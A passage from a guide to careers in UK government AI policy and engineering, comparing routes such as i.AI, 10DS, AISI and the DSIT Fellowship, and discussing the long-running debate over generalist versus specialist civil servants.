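i.AI's engineers had limited control over which problems they worked on. In March 2026, No10 AI Unit's *Public Sector AI Lead* sought someone to run a programme called Big Bets, a set of AI products for the public that began with education and planning. i.AI built the products. The lead in No 10 chose projects that matched the prime minister's priorities and set targets for how fast i.AI and departments should buy, test and expand them. That job paid £73,690 to £80,342, less than i.AI paid many of its engineers.

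Joining i.AI is probably the wrong choice for someone who wants to write AI regulation. Good software can change a public service more than many policy papers do, but building it doesn't give engineers a say in what the law requires of AI companies. The job doesn't automatically lead to a policy post either. The Government Digital Service's list of places where former i.AI staff now work includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the NHS and the Ministry of Justice, but no AI policy team. The list is meant to attract recruits, so it isn't a fair sample, but it does suggest what i.AI considers a good next job.

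### 10DS and the No10 Innovation Fellowship

10DS, which is part of No 10 and so now of OPMC, is closer to ministers. In June 2026 it advertised a *No10 AI Engineer* post at £73,690 to £107,302. The engineer builds systems that help officials, and the prime minister, draft policy advice, search large bodies of evidence and run analyses. An engineer there may see how a decision develops and supply evidence for it, though a policy official still writes the recommendation.

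Applicants sent a CV and personal statement, then took an online technical test, which most people do in Python or R. Those who passed had an interview on four behaviours and two technical skills (building AI applications and software engineering). 10DS offered training and encouraged people to apply even if they did not yet meet every requirement, but it tied pay to technical experience. The advert did not give a contract length, so candidates needed to ask. The employer pension contribution on the starting salary was £21,347, slightly more than i.AI's best-paid engineers get.

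All three posts needed SC clearance, but i.AI normally expected applicants to have lived in the UK for two of the past five years, 10DS for all of the past five, and the No10 AI Unit for all of the past ten. A recent arrival who doesn't qualify for one team may still qualify for another.

The No10 Innovation Fellowship, which began in 2021 and works with 10DS, brings in technologists for shorter periods. By November 2025 it had attracted 14 people, according to the fellowship's *Meet Our Fellows*. They had left jobs in large technology companies, start-ups and universities, and had worked with AISI, i.AI and the Foreign Office as well as No 10.

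Around the start of 2026 the No10 Innovation Fellowship was looking for data analysts, cloud engineers, AI engineers and "forward deployed" engineers, who build tools alongside the people who will use them. The analyst role is the closest to policy. Analysts work with a policy team on short projects, defining a question, gathering data and explaining the findings. The fellowship's *Who are we looking for?* sets out four selection stages: a CV sift, an introductory call, a timed technical exercise followed by an interview about it, and a panel interview with a presentation and scenario exercises.

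*No10 Innovation Fellowship*, a listing on the Effective Altruism website, advertises pay of £85,000 to £200,000 and a term of 6 to 12 months, which may be extended. Fellows can join on a fixed-term contract or on secondment from their employer, and must already have the right to work in the UK. The listing carries a warning that its text is AI-generated, so the details are worth confirming with the scheme.

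In January, Jones (2026), speaking as Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster (a senior Cabinet Office minister), told Parliament that the government would expand the fellowship that year. Starmer's government made that promise, and Burnham's July fact sheet does not mention the scheme. Applicants can ask the fellowship team which roles are open before planning around it.

### AISI as an employer

AISI hires researchers, engineers, policy analysts and operations staff, and describes the process in *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. All applicants send a CV and have two to four interviews. Technical applicants also send a short written statement and take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test. Non-technical applicants are sometimes given a presentation or take-home task, and do not need to answer in the STAR format. Unusually, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality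 for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Non-technical applicants must meet the civil service nationality rules. Anyone relying on indefinite leave to remain should check before applying, because AISI lists it as sufficient but under the rules it generally is not. Technical pay combines a base salary with an allowance, as at i.AI, and AISI gives the amounts in individual adverts.

### The DSIT Fellowship

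The DSIT Fellowship places experts in policy teams. In its brochure for the fourth cohort, DSIT offered 12-month part-time secondments starting in autumn 2026, mainly to people in mid-career or later. Applicants had to be employees, which excluded consultants who own their companies and pay themselves in dividends. They also needed a direct affiliation with one of nine partner bodies, such as the Royal Society, the British Computer Society or the trade association techUK. These conditions exclude most recent graduates. Foreign nationals could apply if they had the right to work in the UK and a UK employer.

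Candidates applied with a statement of up to 300 words, due by 6 May, and then had a "matching conversation" with the team that might host them. DSIT did not expect them to prepare for the conversation. Fellows stay with their employer and keep their salary. The department reimburses the employer for the fellow's time, but only up to the equivalent civil service pay, so the employer of a highly paid engineer would have to cover the difference.

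The brochure listed eight AI placements. One fellow would advise the copyright team on how AI agents might affect the law. Another would study AI's effects on jobs, and a third would help develop the AI Growth Lab, a proposed sandbox for products that current regulation holds back. Fellows agree the details of the work with their hosts. For a senior academic or engineer who wants to influence policy without leaving their job, a fellowship is probably the most direct route.

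DSIT ceased to exist between the application deadline and the planned start. Fellows will presumably move with their host teams, which would put the Growth Lab placement in BIST with the rest of AI policy. The brochure includes a precedent in Asiya Khan, a fellow from the University of Plymouth, who joined DSIT's central team on AI risk and moved to the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, when the department reorganised. Khan's work included methods for measuring harm from AI and a review of foreign laws. Applicants for any later cohort will need to check which department is running it and whether the partner bodies are the same.

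### Vacancies in the AI Taskforce

The official announcements do not make clear whether the AI Taskforce is recruiting outsiders. *AI to power change at the heart of government* sets out the Taskforce's leadership and purpose but gives no staff numbers or recruitment plans. The Taskforce could fill many of its posts by transferring people from DSIT and No 10. Its vacancies might be listed under the Cabinet Office or OPMC, so searching Civil Service Jobs only for the Taskforce's name could miss them.

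### Fixed terms and the routes compared

A fixed-term contract does not guarantee another post when it ends. An engineer who leaves a permanent job to join i.AI on a standard two-year contract in January 2027 would need an extension or another government job to stay in government after January 2029. A new job could pay much less if it had no technical allowance. A fellow in No 10 on a nine-month term might have to start looking after a few months. Before accepting, candidates may want to ask how often the team extends contracts and whether fixed-term staff can apply for vacancies open only to civil servants. Secondees have less to worry about because their old job continues.

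The table gives the 2026 terms and each route's probable host since July.

| Route | Host | Contract | Pay | Selection | Distance from policy decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised AI policy adviser | BIST, Cabinet Office or DCMS | Often permanent | £36,735 to £52,090 in DSIT's adverts | Statement, sometimes CV, then interview | Close: drafts advice for ministers |
| i.AI engineer | GDS, in DCMS | 24 months | £85,000 to £145,000 | Technical test and several interviews | Far: builds tools to meet others' priorities |
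| 10DS engineer | OPMC | Ask 10DS | £73,690 to £107,302 | CV and statement, technical test, interview | Fairly close: builds tools for decision-makers |
| No10 Innovation Fellowship | No 10, in OPMC | 6 to 12 months | £85,000 to £200,000 | CV and letter, call, technical exercise, panel | Varies: analysts work with policy teams |
| AISI | OPMC | Depends on the post | In each advert | CV and interviews, with tests for technical posts | Varies: research or policy |
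| DSIT Fellowship | Host team's new department | 12 months, part-time secondment | Salary from home employer | 300-word statement and matching conversation | Close: advises inside a policy team |

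## Generalists, specialists and the dispute over technical expertise

When DSIT recruited AI policy advisers in 2026, it treated knowledge of AI as desirable but not essential. That is normal in a service built on generalists, officials who move between subjects and are valued for knowing how government works. Specialists are hired and promoted for their expertise in a subject or technique, such as machine learning or economics. People have argued for well over a century about which kind of official should advise ministers, and AI has made the question more pressing.

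### From Northcote-Trevelyan to Fulton

Before the 1850s, many people got government jobs through family or political connections. Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan wrote in their 1854 report on the service that it chiefly attracted "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable", a line reprinted in Civil Service World's *Whitehall wisdom* (2017). They wanted competitive exams and a unified service that let officials transfer between departments. Exams took another 15 years to become the main way in, according to the Civil Service's *Timeless values in an age of change* (2015). Northcote and Trevelyan saw possible advantages in candidates who had studied relevant subjects such as geography or political economy. But Thomas Macaulay's committee on the India service, also reporting in 1854, praised young men from Oxford and Cambridge whose studies had nothing to do with their future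 work. As the two services grew, this difference disappeared and the all-rounder became the ideal.

That account of the tradition comes from its best-known critics, the Fulton Committee, which the government set up in 1966. Its report, *The Civil Service* (1968), called the "cult of the generalist" "obsolete at all levels and in all parts of the Service". Administrators in key jobs rarely stayed longer than two or three years, and often moved to a very different field. Scientists and engineers worked in separate hierarchies, with little access to policy decisions or budgets. The committee put this down partly to their training, which equipped many of them only for their own specialism. One member, Lord Simey, dissented, arguing that administrators learn a great deal on the job and that advising ministers and MPs who are not experts takes judgement as well as technique.

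### Why officials keep moving

Officials still have a strong financial reason to change posts. In the 2010s, departments stopped raising pay automatically with time served, so most people who stay in a post get only the annual award. According to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), an annual review based mainly on published government data, the award for 2025-26 was 3.25%. That is about £1,200 for an HEO on £36,735, the minimum in DSIT's June 2026 advert. Promotion to the bottom of DSIT's SEO scale would raise the same person's salary by £7,885, or 21%. Without promotion, they would need about six years of 3.25% awards to reach that salary.

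Promotion usually means winning a competition for a different post, which may well be in another field. Departments also set their own pay for staff below the senior grades, so even moving to another department at the same grade can bring a pay rise.

An official who wants to reach the top can also see which profession holds the senior jobs. The Monitor gives these shares:

| Profession | Share of all civil servants | Share of senior civil servants |
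|---|---|---|
| Policy | 6.9% | 26% |
| Digital and data | 5.3% | 6% |
| Operational delivery | 54% | 13% |

Policy officials' share of senior posts is nearly four times their share of the civil service as a whole. This does not prove that selection panels favour them, because policy jobs tend to be more senior, while operational delivery includes huge numbers of junior staff in jobcentres and prisons. Digital staff's share of senior posts roughly matches their share of the service, but they are still a small minority of the people who run departments.

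The Monitor measures churn as the share of staff who leave the civil service or move to another department in a year. It fell from 12.7% in 2023-24 to 8.9% in 2024-25, mostly because fewer people moved between departments. The Institute for Government doubts that this is a lasting improvement, since recruitment freezes had probably left officials with fewer jobs to move to. Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*, reported turnover of 6.9% for 2025-26, a five-year low. That figure appears to count only people who left the civil service, so it does not show a further fall from 8.9%.

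Neither figure is a good measure of lost expertise. Both leave out an official who moves from AI regulation to space policy within one department, but the Monitor's figure includes one who moves from AI policy in BIST to AI strategy in the Cabinet Office. Reorganisations also distort the figures. The creation of DSIT and two other departments in 2023 helped to push turnover up, and the break-up of DSIT may do the same.

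The costs are hard to estimate for similar reasons. The FDA's summary of a 2019 Institute for Government study puts the cost of recruitment, training and lost productivity at up to £74 million a year. The study suggests that the indirect costs were higher, and links changes of leadership to the troubles of Universal Credit, a large welfare reform.

### How short is the expertise?

In early 2024 DSIT's core department had 2,275 full-time-equivalent staff. According to the Monitor, 44% of them (about 1,000) belonged to the policy profession and 6% (fewer than 140) to digital and data. These figures somewhat exaggerate the imbalance, because scientists and economists belong to other professions. GDS later brought in about 930 people, most of them probably digital staff, but the July break-up separated them from AI policy.

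DSIT's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025, found that government struggles to recruit digital professionals because the careers it offers are comparatively uncompetitive. Digital and data staff make up a smaller share of its workforce than in other governments, where the benchmark is 6%, or in regulated private industries, where it is 8% to 12%. The review also found that policy and digital staff seldom worked together in teams "founded on mutual respect". The Institute for Government, which reports these findings, found the diagnosis convincing.

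Only 20% of senior civil servants considered themselves digitally upskilled against the government's list of essential skills, although an earlier strategy had aimed to improve the skills of 90% of them. The figure is self-reported, and the list covers skills such as cloud computing and agile project management, so it doesn't measure how many senior officials could judge an AI company's claim that its model is safe. That share is presumably smaller.

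The digital profession has grown by 152% since 2016, although some of that may be better record-keeping. In March 2025 Starmer promised that one in ten civil servants would work in technology and digital roles within five years. More digital staff would not necessarily bring more expertise to AI policy, because the profession includes people who run websites as well as people who understand machine learning. Government also faces obstacles to using AI that hiring more machine learning experts would not fix. In a 2024 National Audit Office survey, 62% of the organisations that replied had struggled to implement AI because they lacked access to good data.

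Pay makes it harder to bring experts into senior posts. Senior civil servants earned 24% less in real terms in 2025 than in 2010. AISI and i.AI partly avoid the problem by paying technical allowances, but a deputy director who manages AI policy does not normally get one.

Technical leadership has also been unstable. GDS had seven heads in ten years. By the end of 2025 the interim government chief digital officer had left DSIT, and the department had decided to give the role's duties to its permanent secretary, the official who runs the department. It advertised the post of government chief technology officer for a term of only 12 months, and both of its directors general for AI and digital were interim appointments. Markson reported that another permanent secretary, Susannah Storey of DCMS, had become head of the digital and data profession. This could give digital staff a powerful advocate,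 provided that running a department leaves her enough time.

### Turning generalists into policy specialists

As head of the policy profession, Tamara Finkelstein proposed keeping the generalist's skills but abandoning the old idea of how officials acquire them. Grama and Thomas support the plan in *The end of the civil service generalist is welcome*, which describes the Institute for Government event where she set it out. In her view, "generalists" have always been experts in understanding Parliament, knowing what ministers need and getting a decision through a complicated institution. They learned this on the job, without a professional community to train them, so outsiders saw it as a "dark art".

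Finkelstein wanted better training, and groups within the profession for officials who work on the same subject. These "policy anchors" would let officials build up knowledge and contacts even if they changed posts. One was emerging for climate and the environment. An AI group could work the same way, and would be more useful now that several departments have AI policy officials.

Lord Vallance, then science minister, agreed at the event that policy is a specialism in its own right. He also defended "moving around a bit", which shows officials different kinds of work. Aaron Maniam of the Blavatnik School of Government took a similar view. Singapore had lengthened its top officials' postings, and the people who dealt with them liked the change, but Maniam thought some movement between posts also discouraged officials from defending their own department's territory.

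DSIT's adverts partly support Vallance, since their essential criteria were all general policy skills. But they also show that Finkelstein's emphasis on subject knowledge had had little effect on AI recruitment. A department can train someone on the job, but the training is worth much less if the person moves to another subject a year later.

Finkelstein's reforms do not remove the financial reason to leave. The Institute for Government would address this by letting officials earn more in the same post and setting minimum terms for some jobs. The digital profession already gives high performers annual rises without a change of role. The Foreign Office uses minimum terms for some posts and has some of the lowest turnover in government, though other factors, such as the nature of diplomatic careers, could explain that. The institute wants the government to evaluate both schemes before extending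 them. Late in 2025 the Cabinet Office was considering pay progression for senior civil servants, but most people who draft AI policy are in lower grades.

### Taskforces and outside technologists

In his January 2026 speech *Move fast. Fix things*, Darren Jones, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, was more interested in how much influence policy officials have than in what they know. He thought the civil service rewarded people for writing policy papers when the public wanted results. The government would therefore "promote the doers, not just the talkers", by giving more weight to front-line, private-sector and innovation experience when filling senior posts. A new National School of Government and Public Services would train officials in technology and AI, replacing expensive outsourced courses.

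Jones also announced taskforces for the prime minister's priorities. They would be able to appoint outside experts quickly for short periods, buy things faster and take more risks than a normal department. According to *Move fast, fix things*, the government's press release on the speech, the No10 Innovation Fellowship would grow to 30 people.

The fellowship had accepted only 0.7% of applicants, which suggests that plenty of technologists will apply to government if the terms suit them. But 30 fellows are very few compared with some 6,700 senior civil servants, and Jones gave their terms as 6 to 18 months. The Fulton Committee thought even two or three years too short for administrators. Fellows need less time to become useful than a generalist who is new to AI, because they already have technical knowledge. When they leave, however, they take what they have learned about government with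 them, and permanent staff have to maintain what they built.

Promoting "doers" also suits some kinds of AI work better than others. A team that builds software for prisons can show that staff use it and that it saves time, but a team deciding what the law should require of AI companies may work for two years before anyone can see results. Until then it mainly produces policy papers, and Jones wanted senior officials to have less experience of writing those.

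In *Government taskforces are not a long-term solution*, written for the Institute for Government, Keenan welcomed the National School and the new hiring criteria but was wary of the taskforces. Jones had cited the Vaccine Taskforce and the Passport Office as successes, but Keenan pointed out that they succeeded in different ways. The Vaccine Taskforce relied on outside expertise and a high tolerance of risk, while the Passport Office recovered through detailed repairs to its existing systems. During the pandemic, the government also bought protective equipment outside its normal procedures, and a scandal followed. Keenan worried most that ministers would spend their time on the taskforces and neglect the system that had made them necessary.

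Love Soper (2026), in *Civil service reform*, criticises the focus on senior staff. HEOs, Grade 7s and Grade 6s do most of the analysis, but reformers tend to treat them as passive recipients of reform. Love Soper designs training for departments and so has an interest in this argument, but it applies well to AI policy, where advice to ministers usually starts with a Grade 7. Love Soper is also more hopeful than Keenan about copying the Vaccine Taskforce, whose staff worked on the science, manufacturing and trial data at the same time. Love Soper thinks ordinary teams could do this too.

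The critics have the stronger argument about lasting capability. A taskforce can recruit good engineers quickly, but it does nothing to keep a good Grade 7 in AI policy for five years. Jones's School might have helped with that, especially alongside better pay for people who stay.

### Which plans survived July

Burnham clearly kept the taskforce model, since the AI Taskforce has the direct line to the prime minister that Jones described. It is less clear whether it also has the other freedoms Jones promised, such as faster hiring and purchasing.

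It is less clear what has happened to the rest of the programme. Louise Haigh now holds Jones's former post of Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, and it is still uncertain whether the fellowship will grow to 30 people. The National School may have better prospects, because Jones intended to fund it from existing budgets and savings on outside training. Antonia Romeo's civil service reform could absorb or replace both the School and the new hiring criteria. Until the government makes this clear, entrants cannot be sure that the School will provide AI training or that a technical background will lead to faster promotion.

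### Building a career from either side

Generalists in an AI team need to know enough to notice when a company or a chatbot is wrong, but they do not have to become engineers. Grama and Thomas argue that officials can check a language model's output only if they know the subject. A sensible starting point is a narrow question that the team has to answer anyway, such as how developers test a model before release. An HEO could read several companies' test reports, learn enough Python to run a simple public test, and ask a researcher at AISI to correct a draft briefing.

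This also produces good material for applications. A certificate from an introductory AI course is weak evidence for a panel that scores examples. A much better example would be discovering that a company had tested its model on questions from the training data, and persuading colleagues to remove the result from a minister's briefing. That shows technical knowledge and also meets the usual criteria on analysis and communication.

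Staying in post long enough to learn all this can be expensive. On DSIT's 2026 pay scales, an HEO who passes up promotion to SEO for two years loses roughly £16,000 before tax. That may be worth it if a consultation is about to become law, since someone who leaves beforehand won't learn which parts of their advice held up once Parliament and the companies had responded to it. Otherwise a promotion within AI policy is usually better than staying put. An HEO who moves from AI regulation in BIST to an SEO post in AI strategy at the Cabinet Office gets the pay rise and still works on AI. Leaving AI for a while makes sense mainly for someone who needs experience they can't get in an AI team, such as taking a bill through Parliament.

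Specialists often lose influence when someone else turns their evidence into advice. If an engineer sends a policy team a 20-page evaluation of a model, the policy team decides which finding the minister sees. The engineer will have more say if they ask to help draft the advice and explain what the finding means for the decision. For example, a test may be too unreliable to set a legal limit on what a model can do, but good enough to decide which companies must report to the government. Knowing the timetable also helps, because evidence that arrives after ministers have settled a bill's contents will probably have to wait for the next bill.

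The Institute for Government recommends secondments between policy and digital teams, and training in policymaking for digital staff. A specialist can ask a manager for either without waiting for wider reform. A secondment also lets a specialist try policy work at little financial cost, provided they keep their technical allowance, which they should check first.

A generalist's career can stall while still looking successful. Two quick promotions are not much use for AI policy if the official had to start from nothing in each new subject, or still passes every technical question to someone else. For specialists, it is a bad sign if, after a year, colleagues ask them only to check facts in finished advice. If neither they nor their manager can name a decision their work has changed, they should look for a team closer to ministers. Those on two-year contracts should start looking well before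 the second year.
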